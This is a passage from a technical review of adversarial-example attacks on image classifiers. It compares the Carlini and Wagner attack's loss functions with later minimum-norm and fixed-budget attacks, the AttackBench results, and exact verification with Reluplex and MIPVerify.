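The method for keeping pixels valid mattered less. With f6, the average distance was 3.47 with the tanh change of variables, 3.41 when the attack clipped the image after each step, and 4.11 when it clipped only the network's input. Tanh did no better than clipping after each step, even though Carlini and Wagner had warned that such clipping can work badly with optimisers that use momentum, such as Adam. In the untargeted experiment in the paper's first version, tanh gave the smaller distance, 1.11 against 1.27. Neither result gives much reason to prefer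 one of these two methods over the other.

### Why raw probabilities fail

A probability barely changes near a confidently classified image but changes quickly near the decision boundary. Suppose there are only two classes, the original class leads the target by a logit margin of 14, and the margin falls steadily to zero along a straight path. The last three columns show how much each loss falls per unit decrease in the margin.

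| Part of path covered | Logit margin | Target's probability | Slope of f4 | Slope of −log F(x)ₜ | Slope of f6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 14 | 0.0000008 | 0.0000008 | 1.00 | 1 |
| a quarter | 10.5 | 0.00003 | 0.00003 | 1.00 | 1 |
| half | 7 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 1.00 | 1 |
| three quarters | 3.5 | 0.029 | 0.028 | 0.97 | 1 |
| just before the boundary | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |

The attack uses a single penalty weight, c, to balance the loss against the distance. If the path has length 1 and the attack penalises squared distance, f4 needs a c of about 4,500 to get past the flat stretch at the start. Near the boundary, where 0.57 would be enough, that c makes the gradient of the loss term almost 8,000 times larger than that of the distance term. On a real network, where many directions lead to the target class, the search then takes whichever direction lowers the loss fastest, however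 long the perturbation becomes. On the same length-1 path, the logit loss needs a c of only 0.14 throughout.

Carlini and Wagner measured the same effect on their networks. The average gradient of f1 was about 2⁻²⁰, or one millionth, around the original image and about 2⁻¹, or one half, at the closest adversarial example. For f4, they tried values of c from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, and the average value needed was about 10⁶. The released L2 program never tries a c above 10⁵ with its default settings.

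This explanation depends on the logits changing steadily along the path. To check this, Carlini and Wagner took the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and followed the straight line from each image to an adversarial example made from it. The target's logit changed mostly linearly, with a correlation above 0.9.

A correlation of 0.9 does not show that a relationship is linear. For example, y = x² has a correlation of 0.97 with x between 0 and 1, even though its slope rises from 0 to 2. But the explanation does not require exactly linear logits, because a logit that curves this much still changes far more evenly than a probability whose slope grows by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

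It does not explain why the loss f1 succeeded every time while f4, which is just as flat at the start, failed on 45% of instances.

### Two kinds of cross-entropy

The 25% penalty does not apply to every form of cross-entropy, because f1 and f5 are both versions of it. The formulas in the paper's first version, from August 2016, make the difference clear. That version ran the experiment untargeted, with s as the original class:

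f1 = log F(x′)ₛ + 1

f5 = −log(2 − 2F(x′)ₛ)

Minimising f1 lowers the log-probability of the original class, while minimising f5 raises the log-probability of all the other classes together. When the network classifies an image confidently, the original class's probability F(x′)ₛ is almost 1, so f1 is nearly flat and f5 is steep. The average distance from the original image to the adversarial example was 2.03 with f1 and 1.11 with f5, and f5 tied with the logit loss.

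In 2016, Carlini and Wagner gave a different reason for f1's poor result. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so f1 rewards the attack for moving further from the original image even after the network misclassifies it. Their 2017 explanation is that f1 is too flat before the image crosses the decision boundary. Both explanations can be true, and neither experiment tests them separately.

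The 2017 paper prints f5 as −log(2F(x′)ₜ − 2), which is undefined because a probability cannot exceed 1. The targeted counterpart of the 2016 formula is −log(2F(x′)ₜ). If Carlini and Wagner ran that version, f5 is the target's cross-entropy minus a constant, which makes it equivalent to the loss that Szegedy and colleagues had used with L-BFGS. f5 came within about 3% of the logit loss. With two classes, the corrected formula is also identical to f7, which would explain why f5 and f7 had such similar results.

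On this reading, the experiment gives strong evidence against using raw probabilities and against lowering the log-probability of the unwanted classes. It gives only weak evidence against raising the target's log-probability, at least on ordinary networks and with a careful search for c.

### The penalty weight, the optimiser and the choice of pixels

To see how much c matters, Carlini and Wagner ran the attack with the logit loss on MNIST, using fixed values of c from 0.01 to 100. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. It always succeeded when c was above 1, but the perturbations grew. They then checked their rule of using the smallest c that works. In 70% of cases, the resulting distance was within 5% of the best found with any c, and in 98% it was within 30%.

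The rule is therefore good on average but unreliable for a single image. In nearly a third of cases it overstated the best available distance by more than 5%. That best distance also came from the same attack, so the true minimum could be lower.

The choice of optimiser affected only speed. Adam was nearly ten times faster than gradient descent, with or without momentum. In 92% of cases, it came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 of its 10,000 steps. Implementations that stop at 1,000 steps, as Baidu's does by default, should therefore usually lose little from that change alone.

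In the L0 attack, the rule for choosing which pixel to freeze mattered more. When Carlini and Wagner ranked pixels by the size of the change, without the gradient, the attack altered 1.5 times as many pixels.

### Later tests of the logit loss

The 2017 experiment covered a narrow range of conditions. The two networks had four convolutional layers and two hidden fully connected layers, and the CIFAR-10 network was only 80% accurate. Neither network had a defence, the comparison of losses used only L2 distance, and every loss was a simple function of the network's final outputs. Later researchers have tested similar losses on much larger networks, mostly using attacks with a fixed L∞ budget, where an attack is judged stronger if it leaves the network with lower accuracy.

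**When the gradient is exactly zero.** Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a nearly flat loss can become completely flat. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) gives an example from a network with two classes and no defence. For one image the logits were 49.2 and −48.6, which makes the second class's probability about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. In 32-bit arithmetic the computed probabilities were exactly 1 and 0, so the cross-entropy gradient was zero and the attack had no direction to follow. (Defensively distilled networks have the same problem.)

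A cross-entropy attack left one of these networks 100% accurate on the test images, even with a budget that let every pixel take any value. That result must be an artefact, because the attack could have turned any image into any other. Replacing the cross-entropy loss with the difference between the two logits reduced the accuracy to zero. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) reports a similar failure with a vision transformer, where extensive tuning did not fix the cross-entropy attack.

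The gradient can weaken an attack well before it reaches zero. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) discusses a defended network on which PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and more than 32% with the logit margin, at the same budget. The size of the cross-entropy gradient varied by several orders of magnitude, while the size of the logit margin's gradient tended to vary by no more than one.

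Cross-entropy also flattens once the wrong class has a probability close to 1. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020) shows that this limits how high a cross-entropy attack can push the wrong class's logit. An attack on the logits has no such limit, which is useful when κ is large.

**The difference-of-logits ratio.** Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed a loss that, unlike the logit margin, does not depend on the scale of the logits:

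DLR = −(Zᵧ − maxᵢ≠ᵧ Zᵢ) / (Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎)

Here y is the true class, and Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 10, 6 and 2 and the first class is correct, the loss is −4/8 = −0.5. Multiplying all three logits by 10 raises the logit margin from 4 to 40 but leaves the loss at −0.5. The loss needs at least three classes.

Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 networks trained for L∞ robustness, using both ordinary PGD with momentum and APGD, their version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. The figures are average accuracies under attack.

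| Attack | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, best fixed step size | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Most of the gain came from switching to logits, and the ratio added at most one point on average. The ratio mainly reduces the number of bad failures. On individual networks, the logit margin was up to 21% worse than the ratio and never more than 5% better. On networks trained for robustness in L2, the distance Carlini and Wagner used in their experiment, the three losses differed only marginally.

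**Tests on minimum-norm attacks.** In *HO-FMN*, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) ran the closest modern equivalent of the 2017 experiment. They took the fast minimum-norm attack, which shrinks its budget after each success and enlarges it after each failure, and made its parts interchangeable. They combined three losses with three optimisers and two step-size schedules, tuned each combination's settings separately, and attacked 12 robust networks in L∞.

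The ratio loss usually did best, while the best optimiser varied between networks. But after careful tuning, the leading combinations performed almost equally well. On one CIFAR-10 network, the top three had median distances of 0.0518, 0.0520 and 0.0522, and the second used cross-entropy.

Mura and colleagues credit the ratio's insensitivity to scale, which they say makes the step size easier to tune. This is unlikely to be the whole reason, because their L∞ attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, which doesn't change when all the logits are multiplied by a positive constant. The ratio also includes a third class, so its gradient can point in a different direction from the gradient of the logit margin.

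The ranking of losses can also reverse between data sets. *LP-BFGS attack* (2022), which describes an attack limited to a fixed number of pixels, reports that cross-entropy was the weakest of three losses on CIFAR-10 and the strongest on ImageNet.

Two recent proposals return to softmax probabilities. In one, *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) keep cross-entropy but rescale the logits at every step to limit rounding errors. In their tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this beat plain cross-entropy and the logit-margin and ratio losses. They argue that losses built on two or three logits discard useful information about the other classes.

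In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used the difference between the highest wrong-class probability and the true class's probability as the attack's loss. This is the untargeted form of f2, one of the worst losses in Carlini and Wagner's 2017 experiments, without its floor at zero. On each of 29 adversarially trained networks, it lowered measured accuracy more than cross-entropy, the logit margin or the ratio did. Its advantage over the best of those three ranged from 0.03 to 1.56 percentage points and was largest on ImageNet.

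The two results are compatible because the attacks use the gradient differently. Xie and colleagues used PGD in L∞, which uses only the gradient's sign, so a gradient of one millionth works as well as a gradient of 1, provided it does not round to zero. PGD also has no distance term that could outweigh a small loss gradient. Carlini and Wagner's attack does have one, and Adam cannot correct an imbalance between the loss and distance gradients because it rescales them together.

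Once the size of the gradient stops mattering, its direction determines which loss is better. With two classes, all these losses depend only on the logit margin, so their gradients point the same way. With more classes, the logit margin depends only on the true class and the highest-scoring other class, while the probability margin also gives some weight to the rest. That fits the larger gains on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes.

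Xie and colleagues also replaced the sign steps with Adam on six of the networks, using a tanh function to limit the perturbation. With the logit margin as the loss and 100 steps, measured accuracy was 0.6 to 1.2 points higher with Adam than with sign steps, so Adam made the attack weaker. In 2016, Adam had been faster than plain gradient descent in a search that also minimised distance, but that advantage did not carry over to this fixed-budget attack.

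## Comparisons with earlier and later attacks

Carlini and Wagner also compared their finished attacks with JSMA, DeepFool and the two gradient sign methods. They used the first 1,000 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the Inception v3 network classified correctly. Their attacks did better in almost every comparison but usually needed much more computation. Newer attacks have matched or outperformed them with far less computation.

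### The 2017 results

The figures below are average distances for the easiest wrong class (on ImageNet, the easiest of 100 sampled classes) and for a random wrong class. Where an attack sometimes failed, the success rate is in brackets and the average covers only the successes. JSMA has a version that uses logits and one that uses softmax probabilities, and each column gives the better of the two.

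| Distance | Attack | MNIST, easiest | MNIST, random | CIFAR-10, easiest | CIFAR-10, random | ImageNet, easiest | ImageNet, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Carlini and Wagner | 8.5 | 16 | 5.9 | 13 | 48 | 410 |
| L0 | JSMA | 17 | 45 | 20 | 58 | none | none |
| L2 | Carlini and Wagner | 1.36 | 1.76 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| L2 | DeepFool | 2.11 | – | 0.85 | – | 0.91 | – |
| L∞ | Carlini and Wagner | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
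| L∞ | Iterative gradient sign | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.0078 | 0.014 | 0.004 | 0.01 (99%) |
| L∞ | Fast gradient sign | 0.22 | 0.26 (42%) | 0.015 (99%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.004 | 0.064 (2%) |

Carlini and Wagner reported that their L0 and L2 attacks found examples with 2 to 10 times less distortion than the best earlier attacks. Most of the results fall in that range, but the L2 improvement on MNIST was only 1.55-fold. The L2 improvement was fivefold on CIFAR-10 and 2.8-fold on ImageNet, and the L0 improvements in the paper's table ranged from twofold to about 4.5-fold. The tenfold figure appears only for the hardest target classes on CIFAR-10, where the L0 attack changed 24 pixels, compared with 240 for the probability version of JSMA and 150 for the logit version.

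For L∞, Carlini and Wagner claimed only similar distances and a higher success rate. Iterative gradient sign also succeeded every time on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so their attack had a higher success rate than that method only on ImageNet, by one or two percentage points. Carlini and Wagner wrote that their attacks were never worse than earlier ones, but iterative gradient sign found smaller perturbations for the easiest classes on CIFAR-10 (0.0078 against 0.0092). Their attack's perturbations were 18% larger, and its coarse threshold steps can account for only 11%, so the search must have missed closer examples for some other reason as well.

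On ImageNet, the three attacks tie at 0.004, about one brightness level out of 255. That is the smallest possible difference between an altered image and the original, so the tie can't show whether one attack is better than the others.

The comparison with DeepFool may also overstate the advantage of Carlini and Wagner's attack. DeepFool makes a single untargeted search, while Carlini and Wagner attacked every wrong class and kept the closest result. They note that this closest distance is zero for any image the network already misclassifies, and the CIFAR-10 network was only 80% accurate. If DeepFool's average does not include the same zeros, the fivefold gap on CIFAR-10 shrinks to about fourfold.

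JSMA has no ImageNet results because it requires too much computation. An Inception v3 input has 299 × 299 × 3 values, so each step would have to examine about 2³⁶ pairs. When Carlini and Wagner dropped the search over pairs, the success rate fell sharply, and they recorded JSMA as always failing. Their L0 attack changed an average of 410 pixels when the target was a random ImageNet class, about 0.5% of the image, compared with 2% of the pixels on MNIST.

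Carlini and Wagner also repeated an experiment in which Papernot and colleagues had used JSMA to alter a completely black image so that a network would classify it as each digit. A person could clearly recognise the 0, 2, 3 and 5 in the JSMA images. The new attacks needed smaller changes, and none of the digits was recognisable in the images they produced.

Carlini and Wagner's L2 and L∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, and about 10 times slower than iterative gradient sign. Their L0 attack was 2 to 10 times slower than an optimised version of JSMA. They did not give exact times because some of their programs attacked hundreds of images at once and others attacked one at a time. No attack took more than a few minutes per image.

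### Replacing the search for c

Much of the Carlini and Wagner attack's computation goes into searching for the penalty weight c. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* reports the best c that the attack found for each MNIST image. The values ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of 65,536, and adversarially trained networks often needed larger values than ordinary ones. Later minimum-norm attacks avoid this search by removing c or adjusting it during a single run.

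The decoupled direction and norm (DDN) attack removes the Carlini and Wagner attack's search for a constant that weighs perturbation size against misclassification. At each step, DDN moves the image a fixed length along the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. It multiplies the perturbation length ε by 1 − γ if the image before the step fools the network and by 1 + γ if it doesn't, then rescales the perturbation to the new ε.

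In the two-pixel example, the boundary is 0.2 away. Suppose γ = 0.05 and the perturbation already points straight at the boundary with length 0.21. The network misclassifies the image, so the attack shortens the perturbation to 0.1995, and the network returns to its original answer. The attack then lengthens the perturbation to 0.2095, shortens it to 0.1990, and so on. Each pair of steps shortens the perturbation by 0.25%, so the attack can approach the boundary without weighing distance against loss.

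This design also makes cross-entropy safer to use. Its gradient can be tiny near the original image, but DDN rescales every gradient to the same length. Whether ε grows or shrinks depends only on the predicted class, not on the size of the loss, which has no upper limit.

In an untargeted test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, DDN took less than 10 minutes and gave better results than the Carlini and Wagner attack, which took over 35 hours. DDN's speed made adversarial training with a minimum-norm attack practical. A CIFAR-10 network trained with DDN kept 67.6% accuracy against perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 0.5, compared with 56.1% for Mądry and colleagues' network. However, they had trained their network against L∞ perturbations, which puts it at a disadvantage in an L2 test.

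The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) extends the idea to L0, L1 and L∞. In those distances, especially the sparse ones, always stretching the perturbation to length ε limits the directions the search can explore. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* therefore treats ε as an upper limit and shortens only perturbations that exceed it. For L0, the attack keeps the ε largest changes and sets the rest to zero. It also returns to the difference between logits as its loss, and makes smaller adjustments to ε as it runs.

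FMN needs no starting value for ε because it estimates the distance to the boundary from the logit margin and its gradient, much as DeepFool does. In the two-pixel example, the first estimate is 1/5 for L2, 1/7 for L∞ and 1/4 for L1. These estimates are exact because the example is linear. On real networks, FMN found smaller perturbations than earlier attacks in L0, L1 and L∞, and ones of similar size in L2.

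ALMA and PDGD keep a weight on misclassification but update it at every step together with the perturbation. ALMA adapts the augmented Lagrangian method, a standard method for constrained optimisation. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports that the unmodified method was too slow to compete, because it finishes a full optimisation before each weight update. ALMA does not wait for this, and it smooths the weight with a running average. It works for L1, L2 and measures meant to track human perception, such as the CIEDE2000 colour difference.

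PDGD, from *PDPGD* (2021), is a primal-dual method that alternates between gradient steps on the perturbation and on the weight. Its companion PDPGD adds a separate step for the distance term, like the shrinkage step in EAD, so it can also handle L0, L1 and L∞.

The attack in *σ-zero* (2024) replaces the L0 attack's long process of elimination by minimising a smooth approximation of L0. L0 has no useful gradient, but a smooth function such as δ²/(δ² + σ) does. With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.3 counts as 0.99 of a pixel and a change of 0.001 counts as 0.001 of a pixel. The attack also sets small changes to zero as it runs, using a threshold that adapts.

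**APGD and AutoAttack** search for adversarial examples within a fixed limit on perturbation size. Each step of APGD takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack from two versions of APGD, one using cross-entropy and one using the difference-of-logits ratio, and two older attacks, FAB and Square Attack. FAB is a minimum-norm attack that moves along the decision boundary, and Square Attack makes random changes and uses only the network's outputs. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

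Combining two equally strong attacks helps when they fool the network on different images. If each attack succeeds on 50 of 100 images, and 40 of those images are the same for both, together they succeed on 60. Croce and Hein fixed every setting in advance so that nobody has to tune the attacks for a new defence.

### AttackBench

New attacks usually beat older ones in the experiments published with them, but the networks, programs and amounts of computation differ from paper to paper. Cinà and colleagues designed AttackBench to remove those differences. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, then a smaller selection on four ImageNet networks.

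Each attack may use up to 2,000 passes through the network per image, with forward and backward passes counted separately. A wrapper around the network counts the passes and returns zero gradients once they reach the limit. It also records the closest adversarial example seen during the run, since some programs return the last image instead.

The score compares robustness curves. A robustness curve gives the network's accuracy under attack at every perturbation budget, so a stronger attack produces a lower curve. For each image, AttackBench takes the smallest distance that any of the attacks found, and these distances define a composite best attack. An attack's optimality score on one network is then

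(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

where ρ is the accuracy on unaltered images, ε₀ is the budget at which the composite's curve reaches zero, and A and A* are the areas under the attack's curve and the composite's curve up to ε₀.

Suppose a network classifies three images correctly, and the composite's distances for them are 0.5, 1.2 and 2.0, while another attack's are 0.6, 1.5 and 2.0. Here each area equals the average distance, so A* is 1.233 and A is 1.367. Since ε₀ is 2, the score is (2 − 1.367)/(2 − 1.233), or 83%.

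An attack can score highly despite sizeable errors. If both attacks needed a distance of 10 for the third image, the weaker attack's score would rise to 98%, even though it would still overstate the first two distances by 20% and 25%. One very robust image can raise the scores of most attacks, so the scores are more useful for ranking attacks on one network than for comparing networks. They also depend on which attacks were tested, and only exact proofs can show how far an attack's result is from the true minimum.

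These are the scores for the Carlini and Wagner L2 attack, as five code libraries implement it, on the five CIFAR-10 networks:

| Network | Best attack tested | AdvLib | Foolbox | CleverHans | ART | TorchAttacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.9% | 96.0% | 95.8% | 95.5% | 84.8% | 65.3% |
| Adversarial training with augmented data | 98.4% | 94.4% | 94.4% | 95.5% | 68.8% | 84.4% |
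| Adversarial training aimed at unseen attacks | 98.0% | 81.3% | 77.0% | 95.2% | 88.6% | 44.8% |
| Defence that obscures gradients | 95.8% | 79.0% | 67.3% | 61.2% | 58.0% | 69.3% |
| Certified defence | 88.7% | 58.2% | 58.3% | 44.0% | 46.6% | 60.3% |

On the undefended network, three of the five versions of the Carlini and Wagner attack come within about three points of the best attack. They still outperform DeepFool, which scores 67%, as they did in 2017. On the certified network, whose training makes its robustness easier to prove, the Carlini and Wagner attack does little better than DeepFool's 57.6%. Its best version averages about 82% over the five networks, compared with 92.9% for DDN.

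The choice of library affects the result as much as the choice of network. On the third network in the table, the CleverHans version scores 95.2% and the TorchAttacks version 44.8%, partly because the programs use their allotted passes differently. On the undefended network, the TorchAttacks version stopped after about 400 of the 2,000 passes it was allowed. The ART version computes the gradients of the two logits separately, so it uses about three backward passes for every forward pass and completes fewer steps within the same limit.

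Results for other attacks also depend on the implementation. APGD's L1 score on CIFAR-10 is 90.9% with the original code but 26% with ART, which restarts the attack five times by default and so uses up its allowance early. A paper that reports robustness under a named attack should therefore also give the library and its settings.

The limit of 2,000 passes is severe for the Carlini and Wagner attack, which can use 180,000 at its usual settings. Cinà and colleagues shortened the attack to fit, and an equal split over nine values of c would leave about 111 steps for each. In the 2017 experiments, Adam usually came close to its final result within 1,000 steps, so many of the shortened searches probably stopped too early. AttackBench thus measures how much an attack achieves with modest computation. The full attack might find smaller perturbations than some in the composite, which comes from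 attacks run under the same limit.

The L∞ version scores 62.5% on average in AttackBench and is among the five worst L∞ implementations on CIFAR-10. Fast gradient sign, with a search for the smallest perturbation that works, scores 62.9% and uses about 60 passes. The best attack, a targeted form of APGD, scores 97.6%. The AdvLib version's results range from 94.9% on one adversarially trained network to 0.6% on another, where it fooled the network on every image but with enormous perturbations. The L∞ attack has to lower its threshold in rounds and search for c as well, so a tight limit on passes probably hurts it more than it hurts the L2 attack. AttackBench includes no version of the L0 attack.

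Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all of the best attacks normalise or project the gradient, so that its size doesn't determine the length of the step. None keeps a fixed step size, and only a few use Adam or momentum. Apart from the rescaling that Adam does, the Carlini and Wagner attack doesn't normalise or project the gradient, and it keeps a fixed step size. This is only a correlation across existing attacks, but it fits the experiments in which Adam made a fixed-budget attack weaker.

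*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a later summary of the benchmark, names σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD as the consistently strong attacks. Researchers still use several of the newer methods as standard tools. For example, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) used the L1 versions of APGD and FMN, along with one other attack, for their experiments in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*

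### Robustness curves and combined attacks

The attack that performs best on average can still fail badly on a particular network. ALMA has the top L2 score on two of AttackBench's CIFAR-10 networks but scores only 37.6% on the network that obscures gradients. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues published a way to choose combinations of minimum-norm attacks for a given amount of computation.

Scionis and colleagues' pool of attacks contains PDPGD, PDGD, FMN, ALMA, DDN, σ-zero and a new minimum-norm version of APGD, which adjusts its budget during the run as FMN does. Attacks can also start from random points or aim at each of the nine most likely wrong classes. A greedy procedure starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds passes where they raise the optimality score most per pass. They used 17 robust networks to choose combinations that take 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image, then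 tested these combinations on 13 others.

They ran the largest combination on all 30 networks and plotted full robustness curves, some of which cross. At an L2 budget of 0.5, the usual one for CIFAR-10, a network trained only against L∞ perturbations keeps 70.3% accuracy, while a network trained against L1, L2 and L∞ perturbations keeps 58.9%. The order reverses at larger budgets, and the areas under the two curves are almost equal.

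Such reversals affect whole rankings. Scionis and colleagues ranked the networks by accuracy under AutoAttack at a range of budgets. In L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places, and in L∞ all 10 ImageNet networks moved by at least two. Rankings also changed with the choice of distance, as the CIFAR-10 network with the best L∞ curve fell into the bottom half for L0, L1 and L2.

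They then compared the 12,000-pass combinations with AutoAttack on the 13 test networks. The table gives the number of networks on which the combination did at least as well as AutoAttack.

| Distance | Optimality score over the whole curve | Accuracy at the standard budget | Average accuracy difference at that budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower than AutoAttack |
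| L2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| L∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The largest gain in L2 was on an ImageNet network, where Croce and Hein's AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 20.3% and the combination reduced it to 15.5%. In L∞, the distance for which AutoAttack has been used most, it remains slightly stronger than the combination at the standard budget.

The accuracy comparison is fairer than the comparison by score. AutoAttack works at one perturbation budget at a time, so Scionis and colleagues had to run it at ten budgets and join the results with straight lines to get a curve. The best-known distances in their score also come from the same pool as their combinations. The attacks also used different amounts of computation. AutoAttack used between 192 and 7,006 passes per image on the test networks, fewer than the largest combination. However, the 4,000-pass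 L2 combination matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks at the standard budget.

Scionis and colleagues suggest a shortcut for comparing two defences. Extra passes can only lower a curve, so if a new defence's curve after 4,000 passes already lies below an established defence's curve after 12,000, a researcher can reject the new one without running more passes. This comparison shows which defence does better under this combination of attacks, but not which is more robust, because the established defence's curve is also only an upper bound, and a stronger attack could lower it further.

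The pool contains only gradient-based attacks, so testing against it can make a defence that relies on gradient masking look more robust than it is. AutoAttack is less prone to this problem because it includes Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

The Carlini and Wagner attack is not in the pool, which is understandable given its AttackBench scores, but an attack with a lower average score can still improve a combination. DDN had the best average L2 score on CIFAR-10 in AttackBench, yet the greedy procedure gave it no passes in any of the L2 combinations. ALMA, with a much lower average, received 1,000 passes even in the smallest combination. Finding out whether the Carlini and Wagner attack catches images that the others miss would require adding it to the pool, and only the new attack would need to be run on the reference networks.

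## Exact proofs: how close the attacks come to the smallest possible change

An exact verifier can measure an attack's error without the comparison to other attacks that AttackBench relies on. Given an image and a distance, it either finds an adversarial example within that distance or proves that none exists. Exact verifiers are slow and have mostly worked on small networks.

### How a verifier proves that nothing is there

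Most exact verifiers rely on the ReLU, the function max(x, 0) that many networks apply at each hidden unit. It turns a negative input into 0 and leaves a positive input unchanged, so it has two straight pieces. If every unit's piece were fixed, the logits would be a linear function of the pixels and the problem would be easy. But each extra unit can double the number of combinations of pieces to check.

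Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, represent the choice of piece by a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If a unit's input x lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output y must satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l(1 − a).

When a = 0, these conditions make y equal 0, and when a = 1, they make y equal x. Their verifier, MIPVerify, adds the limit on the perturbation and the condition that a wrong class has the highest logit, then passes all the conditions to a standard solver. Any solution is an adversarial example. If the solver shows that no solution exists, the network is robust at that image and distance.

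Incomplete verifiers save time by approximating. For example, they may let a, the variable that is 1 when a ReLU is active and 0 when it is not, take any value between 0 and 1. Suppose that the ReLU's input x lies between l = −1 and u = 3. At x = 0 the true output y is 0, but the relaxed conditions allow any y up to 0.75. The verifier then has to consider outputs that the network cannot produce, so it may fail to prove that a robust image is robust. The distances it certifies are valid but often much too small. On small MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best certified L∞ distance was less than half the true minimum.

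Binary search turns these yes-or-no results into a distance. Suppose an attack has found an adversarial example at 0.042 and the true minimum is 0.038. The verifier first checks 0.021 and proves that no adversarial example exists within that distance, so the minimum lies between 0.021 and 0.042. It then checks the midpoint, 0.0315, and keeps halving the interval. After six checks, the minimum must lie between 0.0374 and 0.0381.

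### The test of the Carlini and Wagner attack

Carlini and colleagues ran this search with Reluplex, an earlier exact verifier, and stopped once the remaining range was narrower than 0.001. Their MNIST network had about 20,000 weights, fewer than 100 hidden units and 97% accuracy. They also trained a second copy with Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. For each network and distance measure, they attacked 10 images with each of the 9 wrong classes as the target, which gave 90 runs. The table covers only the runs that finished, and the last column averages the percentage improvements of the individual runs.

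| Network | Distance | Runs finished | Attack's distance | True minimum | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary | L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained | L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained | L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Reluplex ran out of time on 171 of the 360 runs. The L1 runs were harder because encoding L1 distance adds a ReLU for each of the 784 pixels. Six of them finished on the ordinary network, and Carlini and colleagues drew no conclusion from those six.

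The finished runs are not a random sample. On the ordinary network, the attack's average L∞ distance was 0.042 for the finished runs but 0.063 for all 90, so it was about 0.078 for the 52 that timed out. The 12% figure therefore applies to the cases closest to the decision boundary, and the attack's error on the more distant ones is unknown.

Some errors were also much larger than the average. In many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's distance, so the attack overstated the minimum by 43% to 67%. Carlini and colleagues traced the most extreme cases to the start of the search, where gradient descent first moved away from the closest adversarial example and then settled in a worse local minimum. A small initial step towards the true minimum was enough for the attack to find it. Small steps in random directions helped little, which counts against the random restarts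 that Carlini and Wagner had recommended.

When the attack found a change much larger than necessary for one target class, it often did so for other target classes on the same image. For one image of a 9, on the adversarially trained network, the true minimum was between 21% and 47% smaller than the attack's distance. Trying all nine wrong classes and keeping the closest result is therefore a weaker safeguard than it would be if the errors were independent.

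### A proof that adversarial training worked

Several defences had seemed to work only because they blocked the attacks of the time. Exact distances can rule out that explanation because they don't depend on any attack. Reluplex finished on both networks in 35 of the L∞ cases. In those cases, adversarial training raised the average true minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2, so it had moved the decision boundary away from these images.

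The attack alone would have given almost the same answer, since its average distance in those 35 cases rose from 0.042 to 0.18, or 4.3 times. It overstated the distance by a similar proportion on both networks, so the error largely cancelled out in the comparison. In 7 of the 35 cases, however, adversarial training brought the closest adversarial example nearer, by 12.8% on average.

Carlini and colleagues could not explain why Reluplex finished more often on the adversarially trained network. They suspected that this network made less use of the ReLUs' two linear pieces, but found no significant difference in how many units switched pieces between the original image and the adversarial example. That may be the wrong count, because Tjeng and colleagues later found that verification time depends on how many units could switch anywhere within the permitted distance, which can be far more than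 the number that switch between two particular images.

### What a fixed-budget attack misses

MIPVerify found minimum distances 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex, fast enough to check a whole test set. Tjeng and colleagues compared MIPVerify with PGD on four MNIST networks of the same design, each trained to be provably robust at a different L∞ budget. The figures are the percentages of test images that each network misclassifies.

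| Budget | Without an attack | Under PGD | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% |

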